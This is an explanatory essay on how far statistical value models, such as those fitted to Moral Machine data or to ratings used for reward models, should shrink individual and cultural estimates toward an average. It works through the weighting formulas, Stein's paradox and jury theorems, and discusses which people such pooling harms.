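# How far a model of human values should pull individuals and cultures toward the average

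## Value models and the statistics of partial pooling

A value model is a statistical or machine-learned model that predicts what a person or group approves of, prefers or judges right. Social scientists fit such models to survey answers, marketing researchers to purchases, and AI developers to people's ratings of chatbot answers. Modellers nearly always have data on many people but very little about each one. They commonly adjust for this by moving the estimate based on a person's own answers part of the way toward an average over other people, which statisticians call shrinkage. Shrinkage usually makes predictions more accurate overall, but it also tends to make unusual people look more typical than they are. How far to shrink an estimate, and toward whose average, is both a statistical and a moral question.

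### What the models learn from

The Moral Machine, a widely used source of moral judgments, is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two outcomes the car should choose. A session consists of 13 dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each visitor by eighteen weights, one for each abstract feature of the people at risk, such as being old, female or a doctor. The 13 choices from one session are too few to determine all eighteen weights.

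Marketing researchers have faced the same shortage for decades. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, say that surveys about hypothetical products usually provide ten to twenty tasks per person, and supermarket records a few dozen purchases.

With ratings of AI answers, the problem often starts with how the dataset is built. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes two well-known datasets. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores, with no record of who gave which rating, so developers cannot use it to model individual raters.

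People also contradict themselves. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and included the same six comparisons twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among annotators (the people who label data for AI systems), cites a self-contradiction rate of about 25 percent across four language tasks.

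Removing a few careless raters would not fix this inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in the PluriHarms dataset varies by degree across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones. Researchers usually can't detect the inconsistency because they typically give each participant a moral survey only once, as *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out.

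### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

A modeller with only a little data on each of many units, whether people or countries, can treat them in three ways. No pooling estimates each unit from its own data alone. Complete pooling gives every unit the same estimate, computed from all the data. Partial pooling estimates each unit from its own data and everyone else's, relying more on the unit's own data when there is more of it.

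The textbook example of partial pooling concerns radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil. The University of Toronto's lecture notes *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models* use 919 radon measurements from 85 counties in Minnesota. Some counties have a single measurement and one has 116. Lac Qui Parle County has two, both high. The estimate for the county is 2.60 on a logarithmic scale with no pooling, which uses the average of its own two measurements, and 1.22 with complete pooling, which uses the average for all the houses. The hierarchical model in the notes, in which houses belong to counties and the counties' true levels come from a common distribution, gives an estimate of 1.61.

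In *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, Gelman (2004) tested the three approaches on the same houses by hiding one measurement at a time and predicting it. The typical error was 0.84 with complete pooling, 0.86 with no pooling and 0.79 with partial pooling. Partial pooling improved the predictions modestly. The other two results show that ignoring the differences between units can be about as bad as taking every noisy difference at face value.

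Some value models use complete pooling, and others use none. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses no pooling. It fits a separate set of 24 moral weights to each country's Moral Machine answers. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose fitted model does worse than a coin flip, which leaves 137 countries. A country with 900 complete scenarios therefore gets no estimate, whereas partial pooling would have given it one that also used other countries' answers.

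A reward model is trained on people's comparisons or ratings of AI answers, and developers use its scores to train an AI system. Early reward models used complete pooling, meaning they had a single scoring function for all users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. The two answers end up with about the same score, and neither user gets what they wanted.

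Kim and colleagues compared all three approaches on Moral Machine data. They fitted models to each person's first eight choices in samples of 4 to 128 people, then predicted each person's remaining five. A model that treated every person in isolation did not improve as the sample grew, since one person's answers had no bearing on another's estimate. Models with a single set of weights for everybody did improve. The hierarchical model also improved, and it predicted better than the models with a single set of weights, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its allowing for individual differences. Because they treated each random sample as one group in this test, the result supports pooling data across people but is not evidence that they should be pooled by country or culture.

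### The weighting formula

How far partial pooling moves an estimate follows from a short formula:

estimate = w × own mean + (1 − w) × centre, with w = τ² / (τ² + V)

The own mean is the average of the person's own answers. The centre is the value toward which the estimate moves, for instance the average over everybody. The own-data weight, w, is a number between 0 and 1: the share of the estimate that comes from the person's own answers. The between-unit variance, τ², measures how much people's true values differ from one another. The sampling variance, V, measures how uncertain the person's own mean is, and it equals the noise variance of a single answer divided by the number of answers. (A variance is an average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is back on the original scale.)

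Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, write the same relation using a shrinkage factor B = V/(V + A), where A is τ² and w = 1 − B. The formula is exact when true values and answer noise are both normally distributed. Liu and Zhang note that it holds approximately for data made of choices between options.

Suppose people rate their approval of some practice from 0 to 100. True approval varies between people around a centre of 50, with variance τ² = 400, or a standard deviation of 20 points. A single answer has a noise variance of 900, or a standard deviation of 30 points. One person's answers average 90.

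| Number of answers | V | w | Estimate | Remaining uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.31 | 62 | 17 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.80 | 82 | 9 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.94 | 88 | 5 |

Moving somebody from 90 to 62 is justified because few people have a true approval of 90, which is two standard deviations above the centre. Far more people have a true approval of 65 or 70, and it is not unusual for their answers to overshoot by 20 or 25 points. The average true approval among all the people who would answer 90 when asked once is 62. If this person's true approval is 90, however, the estimate is 28 points too low.

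The result depends on τ² as much as on the number of answers. If people differed less, with τ² at 100, nine answers averaging 90 would give w = 0.5 and an estimate of 70 instead of 82. The formula gives complete pooling at τ² = 0 and approaches no pooling as τ² grows. Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, treat complete pooling and no pooling as special cases in which the higher-level variance is zero or infinite.

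The same arithmetic gives the radon figures. The variance between counties is 0.096 and the variance of a single measurement within a county is 0.637, so two measurements give V = 0.318 and w = 0.23. With a centre of 1.31, the estimate for Lac Qui Parle is 1.61. The plain average is 1.22 rather than 1.31 because it counts every house once, so two large counties supply almost a quarter of it. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) shows that when the modeller has no prior opinion about the centre, each unit counts toward it in proportion to its own w. A unit with poor data therefore moves further toward the centre and also contributes less to it.

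The analyst can estimate both variances if each person answers many times. The scatter within a person's answers shows the noise, and the scatter between people's averages, minus the noise left in those averages, shows τ². If each person answers once, the analyst sees only the sum of the two variances, which would be 1,300 in the example. Splitting it into τ² = 400 and noise of 900 gives an estimate of 62 for the person who answered 90, while τ² = 900 and noise of 400 gives 78. Both splits fit the data equally well. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly warns that when labelled data has few annotators and few repeats, the annotators' real tendencies can become impossible to separate from other sources of variation. PRISM's design causes a related difficulty when only one person has rated a conversation, because a high score may reflect a generous rater or a good answer.

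### People, regions and the world

The two-level model assumes that nothing distinguishes the people in the pool before they answer, which statisticians call exchangeability. This is a strong assumption about, for example, a Dane and a Bolivian. Adding a third level relaxes it by grouping people within regions and regions within the world.

A region's average is also an estimate, and it is less certain when few people there have answered. The model moves it toward the world average using the same formula, with the variance between regions in place of τ² and the uncertainty of the regional average in place of V. It then pulls each person in the region toward this adjusted average. Someone with few answers therefore ends up near the regional average if the region is well sampled, but near the world average if it is barely sampled, because the regional estimate has already moved there. The third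 level also affects how strongly individuals are pulled. People within a region usually differ less than people across the world, so τ² and w are smaller, and the pull toward the regional average is stronger than the pull toward a world average would have been.

In Kim and colleagues' model, each respondent's weights scatter around a group norm, and the group norm has a distribution of its own. The model also includes correlations between weights. A culture that values infants highly will probably value pregnant women highly too, so answers about one help estimate the weight on the other. Kim and colleagues centre the distribution at the top of the hierarchy on zero, which means indifference to every feature. Every hierarchy needs some assumption at the top, since no higher level can inform it, but with enough respondents the choice of zero hardly matters.

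### Shrinkage under other names

Many modellers shrink estimates without calling it shrinkage. For the person at 90, they might choose the number m that minimises the sum of the squared distances between m and each of the person's answers, plus 2.25 times the squared distance between m and 50. The solution is 62 for one answer, 82 for nine and 88 for thirty-six, the same as before. The 2.25 is the noise variance divided by τ², and it means the centre counts as much as 2.25 extra answers of 50.

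The added term is a penalty, and the method is penalised regression, of which ridge regression is the best-known kind. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser present it as the remedy for questionnaires with few answers per person, where small changes in the data can greatly alter estimates made separately for each person. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* penalises each consumer's distance from the population mean. Its methods pull estimates toward the mean, as a hierarchical model does, but by a different amount, because the two approaches set the strength of the penalty differently.

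*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-generation system that uses partial pooling to predict which of two pictures a user will prefer. Each user's weights consist of a part shared by all users plus a personal deviation, which is penalised. For users with 31 to 60 past choices, the model predicted 77.1 percent of new choices correctly, against 69.3 percent with one set of weights for everybody. Removing the shared part lowered accuracy only slightly, to 76.4 percent. But that simpler version still penalised the size of the weights, which shrank each user toward zero, meaning no preference between pictures.

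*Ditto* (2020) applies the idea to federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train models without sharing their data. Each participant gets a personal model, with a penalty for its distance from one global model. If the penalty is zero, the personal models are separate, and as it grows they move toward the global one.

Shrinkage can occur even without an explicit penalty. If a developer starts every user's model from the same settings and trains it only briefly on that user's data, the model stays close to those settings. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) proves that in the linear case, stopping early is exactly equivalent to assuming a normal distribution around the starting point, which is also what produces the pull in a hierarchical model. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural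 networks"* (2026) objects to extending this result beyond linear regression and its other specific assumptions. The objection seems right. For a large neural network, the developer can expect some pull toward the starting point but has no formula for calculating w.

The centre is also hidden in pretrained models. Liu and Zhang predicted the later purchases of 98 yogurt buyers. A model with the same tastes for everyone picked the right brand 48 percent of the time, a hierarchical model 75 percent, and a network pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables 77 percent in its best configuration. The network also pulls estimates based on sparse evidence toward a centre, but that centre lies in its pretrained weights. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that a user cannot inspect it or tell in which direction a given consumer's estimate has moved.

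### What someone has to choose first

An analyst with enough repeated answers can estimate w from the data, and in most applications should. But someone must first decide what to estimate, whose errors count and which centre to use.

Suppose a participant favours one kidney patient on Monday and the other on Thursday. The recorded answers don't show whether the participant was tired or had reconsidered. If fatigue caused the change, it counts as noise and lowers w, the weight on the participant's own answers. If the participant thought it over and changed their mind, Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow the change.

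The statistician Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that shrinkage can lower the total error over three or more units whatever their true values, but the error for some units can rise even as the total falls. Morris and Lysy, who use hospital ratings as their example, ask whether administrators would agree to have errors about their hospitals traded off at equal weights. The same question arises for people and cultures. The centre matters just as much. With one answer of 90 and the same variances, a centre of 80 gives an estimate of 83, whereas a centre of 50 gave 62.

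Fairall and Glinnan call their version of the hierarchy "a researcher-specified pooling device" and advise researchers to report results over a range of pooling strengths. Xu and Jurgens go further and call pooling a normative choice, because a single consensus can erase minority viewpoints. If they are right, a better estimate of w is not enough to determine how far a model should move an individual or a culture toward the average. That also depends on the model's purpose and on obligations to the people whose views it estimates.

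## What the model is trying to estimate

A person's answers to a moral survey can be evidence of four things: what they judge now, what they would judge on reflection, what their group holds, and what is right. Other people's answers are relevant to each of these in a different way, so a modeller has to choose which one to estimate before asking how far the estimate should move toward the average.

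### Four targets

When the model is estimating what a stranger judges now, the average is evidence only because people resemble one another. If most people approve of something, the stranger probably does too. The stranger's own answers are much better evidence, and with enough of them the average hardly matters, so the weighting formula fits this target well.

The model could estimate a person's reflective judgment, meaning what they would conclude after thinking a question through. People hold some views because of a factual mistake, or because they have never compared those views with others they hold. Asking the same question again does not fix this, so even a long record of answers may misstate their reflective judgment. The most useful average here is one over similar people who have already thought the question through.

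*Group norm.* Kim and colleagues define a group's norm as the mean of its members' moral weights. The sample average then estimates the norm directly, and any one member's answers matter only as part of the sample. The norm may be a view that nobody holds. If half of a group rates a practice at 10 and the other half at 90, the norm is 50.

If the model is trying to estimate *moral truth*, there is one correct answer, which everyone perceives imperfectly. People's answers are then like readings from many thermometers in one room, and the differences between them count as error. Because the true value is the same for everyone, the between-unit variance τ² is zero and the formula gives complete pooling.

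### A pacifist with one answer, then a thousand

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they approve of a country fighting back against an invader. The average answer is 70. People's present views have a variance of 400 around that average, and the noise in a single answer has a variance of 900. A committed pacifist answers 10, and later averages 10 across a thousand versions of the question.

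| Target | Estimate after one answer | Estimate after a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Present judgment | 52 | 10 |
| Reflective judgment, if reflection removes mistakes that set people apart | 56 | 25 |
| Reflective judgment, if reflection moves people in random directions | 52 | 10 |
| Norm of a group of 1,000 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Moral truth, from 1,000 unbiased and independent judges | 69.9 | 69.8 |

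For this judgment, a thousand answers raise w from 0.31 to 0.998, so a model that still gave 52 would be wrong about the pacifist.

The two rows for reflective judgment both assume that reflection leaves the average at 70, but they differ in how it changes individual views. In the first row, 100 of the 400 points of variance between people come from mistakes that reflection would remove, so unusual views are partly the product of unusual mistakes. However often the pacifist repeats the answer, the own-data weight can't rise above 300/400, or 0.75, and the estimate stops at about 25. In the second row, reflection shifts people away from their present views, with upward and downward shifts equally likely. The best guess about where the pacifist will end up is then the pacifist's present view, so the prospect of reflection justifies no extra shrinkage. Finding out which assumption is right requires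 interviewing people before and after they reflect, which an ordinary survey doesn't do. A committed pacifist has probably thought about war more than most respondents have, which is a reason to expect reflection to change the pacifist's view less.

The last two rows have the same numbers because the arithmetic is the same. If the other 999 people have answered once each, the pacifist's thousand answers raise the pacifist's share of the average from 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent. Those answers leave no doubt that this person is a pacifist, but they don't show that pacifism is right, because someone who was consistently mistaken would give the same answers. The two targets differ because, even after every member has answered fully, the average can be very wrong about whether a country may fight back, while it can't be wrong about a norm defined as the members' average.

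### The argument that dissent is error

The case for pulling the pacifist most of the way to 70 depends on the last target. It assumes that the question has the same true answer for everybody, that people's judgments track this answer better than chance, and that their errors are independent and so tend to cancel out. If all of that holds, a judgment far from the average is more likely to be a mistake than an insight that most people missed, and a model should pool heavily.

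The formal version is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if all voters have the same probability of being right, above one half, and are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

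A value model usually averages ratings or weights instead of counting votes, and averaging needs a stricter assumption. The average of many estimates approaches the truth only if individual estimates are correct in expectation, meaning that their errors above and below the truth cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition essential and suspicious. It is especially doubtful for extreme values. If the correct rating for fighting back were 0, every wrong answer would be too high, because the scale has nothing below 0. The average would then lie above the truth even among honest and careful judges, and shrinking individual ratings toward it would move the correct ones away from 0.

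### Whether there is one truth to track

The argument for heavy pooling fits best with moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what people think or do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes several rival views, and each changes what the average could be evidence of. On a simple subjectivist view, a pacifist who calls war wrong is reporting disapproval of war, so the truth of the statement depends on the pacifist's present judgment. For relativists who tie moral truth to a group's standards, the relevant evidence is the judgments of people who share those standards, and a world average mixes answers to different questions. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral conviction is an attitude, such as a desire, and not a belief, so there is nothing for the average to be accurate about.

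The argument does not require full moral realism. The encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems points out that the moral fact could be one that a society has constructed, provided the society settled it before people gave their judgments. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe another possibility, in which the fact is what most members of a group really prefer, and individuals can be mistaken about their own preferences. A large vote may then track the majority's true preference well. That would justify a confident estimate of what the group wants, but it would not show that people with other preferences were mistaken.

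Realists can also point to cases where disagreement has faded, such as slavery, as a sign that people are converging on something real. The philosopher John Mackie instead explained differences in moral codes by differences in how people live. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is compatible with there being moral facts. But it weakens agreement as evidence, because if a shared way of life produces people's approval, their judgments are not independent.

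### Whether people are competent and independent

Mackie's example involves what the jury literature calls a common cause, something that influences many judgments at once. Even voters who cast secret ballots and never speak to each other may have seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

If the errors of any two people have a correlation of just 0.1, the average of a million people is only as accurate as the average of ten people with independent errors. Suppose a dissenter is as reliable as any one of the million, but their errors are independent of the majority's. The best combined estimate gives the dissenter about 9 percent of the total weight, rather than one millionth. The pacifist gets this extra weight only if their errors are also independent. A thousand pacifists from one religious tradition share an influence on their views,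 so their errors may be correlated with each other.

Theorists have tried to save the theorem by holding the common causes fixed. Given the same evidence and background, people's remaining errors may well be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that this fix undermines the assumption of competence, because people may be right more often than not across all questions but not on those where the shared evidence misleads. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in the camera footage. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they all see the same footage.

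They propose a weaker assumption, that people are competent on more questions than they are incompetent on. Larger groups still do better under it, which favours pooling, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. A very large majority is right about as often as its members' shared circumstances favour the right answer. If a culture's shared circumstances mislead its members on one moral question in five, a survey of the whole culture gets one question in five wrong, and no one can tell from the answers alone which questions those are.

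A bias that the majority shares is therefore the hardest case for heavy pooling. Self-interest is one plausible source, since people resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do. Most respondents to a survey on the ethics of eating meat eat it, so if they are mistaken, they are likely to be mistaken in the same direction. In the example of the invaded country, suppose the correct rating is 30 and a common upbringing has raised the average to 70. The pacifist's rating of 10 is then 20 points too low, and the average is 40 points too high. Moving the pacifist's rating to 52 increases its error slightly, to 22 points, and moving it to 70 doubles the error to 40. Raising it by 20 points would make it correct, but no one could work that out from the survey.

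A modeller could instead give more weight to better judges. When voters are independent, the most accurate rule weights each voter by competence and gives a negative weight to anyone who is wrong more often than right. Researchers can check medical diagnoses or weather forecasts against outcomes, but moral surveys have no answer key. If the modeller measures competence by agreement with other respondents, dissenters count as incompetent by definition, so the argument for giving them less weight is circular.

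### What disagreement asks of the dissenter

Philosophers have debated the related question of how a dissenter should respond to disagreement from an epistemic peer, someone who is as well informed and as good at reasoning. Conciliationists think you should become less confident in your belief or give it up, while defenders of steadfastness think you may sometimes keep it. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, who takes a conciliatory view on morality, argues that your belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. McGrath argues that many beliefs about contested issues, such as capital punishment, fail this test.

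McGrath also treats being an outlier as a reason not to count somebody as a peer, whatever their other credentials. This seems to favour pulling the pacifist toward the average, though how strongly depends on how many of the opposing judgments are independent, and those judgments may have common causes. It is also hard to establish who counts as a peer without taking sides. A pacifist and a soldier can agree on who is better at arithmetic, but each will judge the other's reliability about war partly by the other's views on killing, duty and the state.

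Even if conciliationism is correct, it does not justify shrinking a rating toward the average. It implies that the pacifist should be less sure that fighting back is wrong. But being unsure whether an act is wrong is different from moderately approving of it, and an estimate of 52 on an approval scale means moderate approval. Conciliationism is also a claim about what people ought to believe. If a pacifist ought to defer to the majority but hasn't, a model of present judgments should still predict a pacifist's answers.

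### What Kim and colleagues estimated

The 2018 model by Kim and colleagues is an early value model that places individuals under a group norm, and its design shows how easily the targets run together. The model gives each outcome of a dilemma a value by adding up a person's weights for the features of the characters who would survive. The probability that the person chooses to swerve is then

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

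where U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course. When the two outcomes are equally good, U is 0 and the probability is one half.

Kim and colleagues used eight judgments from each person to predict five more, with samples drawn from 10,000 Moral Machine respondents. They compared the hierarchical model with three benchmarks. The first two used a single set of weights for everyone. One weighted the characters and circumstances, such as a red light, directly. The other weighted more abstract features, so that a weight on being old applied to every elderly character. The difference in performance between these two measures what abstraction adds. The third benchmark modeled each person in isolation, and Kim and colleagues interpreted the hierarchical model's advantage over it as the benefit of using information about the group.

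Kim and colleagues write that a group can be a country, a culture or a region, and as an illustration they inferred a norm for 99 Danish respondents. The groups in the prediction test were random samples, so the norm that improved the predictions was the average of a mixed set of people, and no community holds its members to it. The prior mean of zero for that norm isn't a moral view from any culture either, because somebody who held it would choose at random between saving one person and saving five.

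The score on the five held-out choices measures how well the model estimates people's present judgments. It doesn't measure whether the average is a good guide to what people would think on reflection, or to what is right. A prejudice that most respondents share would improve the model's accuracy, because it would make their choices easier to predict.

Kim and colleagues looked for a way to tell mistakes from convictions. Using 22,451 judgments from 1,727 respondents in the United States, they found that people took longer over dilemmas where the model put the probability of swerving near one half. They suggest that when somebody takes a long time and then makes a wrong decision, an AI system should infer that the person probably made a mistake. Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, also uses response times to help infer people's values.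 Response times are promising for estimating present judgments, because they offer evidence about noise that doesn't come from the average. A pacifist who rejects war instantly and every time is probably not confused about the question. But speed isn't evidence that the pacifist is right, and calling a decision wrong requires a standard that response times can't provide.

### The theory of moral learning behind the model

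The hierarchy comes from *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), which describes how a child who sees only a few adults make a few moral decisions can learn principles that apply to strangers. In the model, people differ in how much weight they give to themselves, kin, their in-group, everybody, people they exchange favours with, and members of a wider cooperative community. The learner assumes that each person's weights vary around a norm for their group, and infers the norm and the individual weights together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention alternatives, including a single norm for all people, which would mean assuming that moral views do not vary systematically between groups.

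In this theory, the learner first works out what other people value and then decides what to value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two processes for the second stage. In external alignment, the learner moves toward the values of the people they care about. The learner minimises the squared distance to each of those people's weights, scaled by how much the learner values that person, so the result is a weighted average. In internal alignment, the learner changes principles that conflict with their own attachments. For example, a father with a low opinion of gay people learns that his child is gay and comes to give more weight to everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

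External alignment spreads and averages existing values but cannot produce new ones. In simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 20 agents began with narrow loyalties, and some agents in each generation formed an attachment to another agent chosen at random. When a quarter of them did so, impartial principles predominated after three generations. With internal alignment switched off, the society's values barely changed. These results come from a simple model, not from observations of real moral change, but they illustrate how dissent can carry information. Someone who has changed their mind because of an experience that others haven't had will look like an outlier, and the average will reflect almost none of what they learned.

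This is also a reason to keep estimating values separate from adopting them. Pulling a noisy estimate of the pacifist's view toward a group norm is a way to guess what the pacifist thinks. Giving an AI system the resulting values is a further step, closer to external alignment, and needs its own justification. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that engineers could build machines that learn values in the way they describe. Their simulated society had two groups of equal size with similar values, so they leave open when a minority's values survive over generations and when the majority absorbs them.

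### Estimating views and combining them

A self-driving car can't act on 10,000 sets of moral weights at once, so someone has to turn them into one decision. Kim and colleagues say they left this step out. They point to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* as a natural complement to their work, and it is one of several proposed rules for combining people's preferences.

If the target is a moral truth, combining people's judgments produces the estimate. For present and reflective judgments, estimating and combining are separate tasks, and a model can estimate the judgments well without settling how to combine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two standards for combining them. Under an epistemic standard, the best procedure is the one that most often gives the correct result, which may mean giving better judges more weight. Under a procedural standard,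 the procedure must treat people fairly, for example by counting everyone equally. The pacifist then has a claim to be counted as a pacifist even if pacifism is mistaken.

Shrinkage at the estimation stage can unintentionally undermine this claim. Suppose 100 people rate the invaded country's resistance once each. Twenty answer 10 and eighty answer 85, so the average is 70. With w at 0.31, the twenty move to about 52 and the eighty to about 75. The average is still 70, so a rule that uses only the average gives the same result. But a rule that counts people below 50 as opponents now counts none instead of twenty. In effect, the majority's answers count twice, once in its own estimates and again in the minority's.

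The raw count isn't right either, since a single answer is noisy. It is better to keep the uncertainty around each estimate, which here has a standard deviation of about 17 points. Each of the twenty then has a 46 percent chance of being a true opponent, and each of the eighty about a 7 percent chance, for an expected total of about 15. If a modeller passes on only the single best guess for each person, no opponents are left to count in the vote.

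## Accuracy in total and accuracy for each person

The usual argument for shrinkage is that it reduces the total error, summed over everyone in the model. But it makes some people's estimates worse, mostly those of people whose true values lie far from the centre. Statisticians have known about this harm for more than fifty years and have several ways of limiting it.

### Stein's theorem

Suppose a modeller wants to estimate k true values and has one measurement of each. The measurements are independent, and each is normally distributed around its true value with the same known variance V. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate. Each estimate then has an expected squared error of V, so the expected total squared error is kV.

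In 1956 Charles Stein proved that when k is three or more, some other rule has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. James and Stein published an explicit rule of this kind in 1961. With V set to 1, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

estimate = centre + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (measurement − centre)

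The centre is any value the modeller fixes in advance, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the centre. The factor in front of the last bracket takes the place of the own-data weight w. When the true values differ a lot, S is large and the rule shrinks little, so the modeller doesn't need to know τ² beforehand. The expected total error is at most

k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + D)

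where D is the sum of the squared distances between the true values and the centre. This is always less than k. With ten true values, for example, separate estimates have an expected total error of 10. Shrinkage lowers it to 2 if all ten true values equal the centre, and to 9.4 or less if D is 100. A badly placed centre makes the gain small but can't turn it into a loss. The modeller can also use the average of the measurements as the centre, which requires at least four units and replaces k − 2 with k − 3.

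The rule works because noise spreads the measurements out. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012) reconstructs Stein's original reasoning, which starts from the fact that the measurements' squared distances from the centre add up, on average, to k more than those of the true values. Moving all the measurements inward corrects part of this excess. *Galtonian Perspective on Shrinkage Estimators* (Stigler, 1990) explains the same result through regression, which Francis Galton studied in the 1880s. Separate estimates use the line that predicts a measurement from a true value. But a modeller has the measurement and wants the true value, so they need the line that predicts in the other direction, which is flatter.

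### Pooling things that have nothing in common

The proof does not require the true values to be related. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* (Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, 2017) discusses an example in which a statistician estimates the batting averages of 18 baseball players and the share of cars in Chicago that are foreign. Moving all 19 estimates toward their common average lowers the expected total error, even though the batting averages are unrelated to the share of foreign cars.

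The direction in which shrinkage moves an estimate also depends on how the statistician records the data. Suppose 40 percent of the cars in a Chicago sample are foreign, and the average of the 19 figures is about 27 percent. Shrinkage lowers the estimate for foreign cars below 40 percent. If the statistician had recorded the share of domestic cars, 60 percent, shrinkage would have lowered that instead, which implies that more than 40 percent of the cars are foreign. Both versions reduce the expected total error.

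A value model has this problem if it pools answers to different questions. Approval of euthanasia and approval of tax evasion have no natural common direction, so the modeller could record the share that approves of one and the share that disapproves of the other. Pooling different people's answers to the same question is safer. If the centre is the average of those answers, reversing the scale for everybody also reverses the centre, so each person's estimate keeps its meaning.

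### Roberto Clemente's batting average

Efron and Morris tested the rule on the 1970 baseball season. They used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 at-bats to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from earlier years to be an exceptionally good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be unfavourable to the rule.

The players' early results differed only slightly more than luck would explain, so the rule gave each player's own data a weight of only 0.21 and moved each estimate about four-fifths of the way toward the group average of .265. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gives each measurement a variance of 1, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players.

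Shrinkage made the prediction for Clemente slightly worse. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 over the rest of the season. The shrunken prediction of .290 was .056 too low, whereas his early average was .054 too high. The harm was tiny, although statisticians now treat Clemente as the standard example of an outlier who suffers from shrinkage. A better reason for concern is that anyone who followed baseball knew he was unusual, and the rule did not use that knowledge.

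Thurman Munson also had an extreme start, but his was mostly bad luck. He hit .178 at first and .316 over the rest of the season, so the shrunken prediction of .244 was much closer than his early average. A modeller could not have known from the first 45 attempts alone that Clemente's start reflected unusual ability and Munson's did not.

### Who loses

The harm to one person follows from the weighting formula. Suppose a person's true value lies at a distance d from a fixed centre. The expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

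w²V + (1 − w)²d²

The first term is the noise that remains after shrinkage, which is less than V. The second term comes from bias, because on average the estimate falls short of the true value by (1 − w)d. The person's own mean has an expected squared error of V, so shrinkage helps only if the two terms add up to less than V. As Fairall and Glinnan show, this happens when d² is below V(1 + w)/(1 − w). Putting in w = τ²/(τ² + V) gives a simpler condition:

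d² < 2τ² + V

On the earlier approval scale from 0 to 100, the centre is 50, τ² is 400 and each answer has a noise variance of 900. If somebody's true approval is 90, d² is 1,600. Shrinkage helps slightly after one answer, when the limit on d² is 1,700, but makes the estimate less accurate after nine answers, when the limit is 900.

| Answers | Expected squared error of own mean | Shrunken, true value 50 | Shrunken, true value 90 | Shrunken, average over everyone | Share of people harmed |
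|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 85 | 852 | 277 | 4% |
| 9 | 100 | 64 | 128 | 80 | 13% |
| 36 | 25 | 22 | 28 | 24 | 15% |

The last column assumes that true values are normally distributed. As people supply more answers, the share of people harmed rises toward 16 percent, but the harm to each of them shrinks because w approaches 1. Most of the benefit goes to people near the centre, especially when data are scarce.

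In *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019) found a similar pattern in seventeen experiments that Facebook ran on the wording and layout of messages to its users. They treated the measured effect of each version of a message as its true effect, then simulated experiments with a fifth of the data. Shrinkage reduced the total error by about 15 percent on average. It improved the estimates for 85 to 90 percent of the versions, but tended to worsen them for versions with extreme effects.

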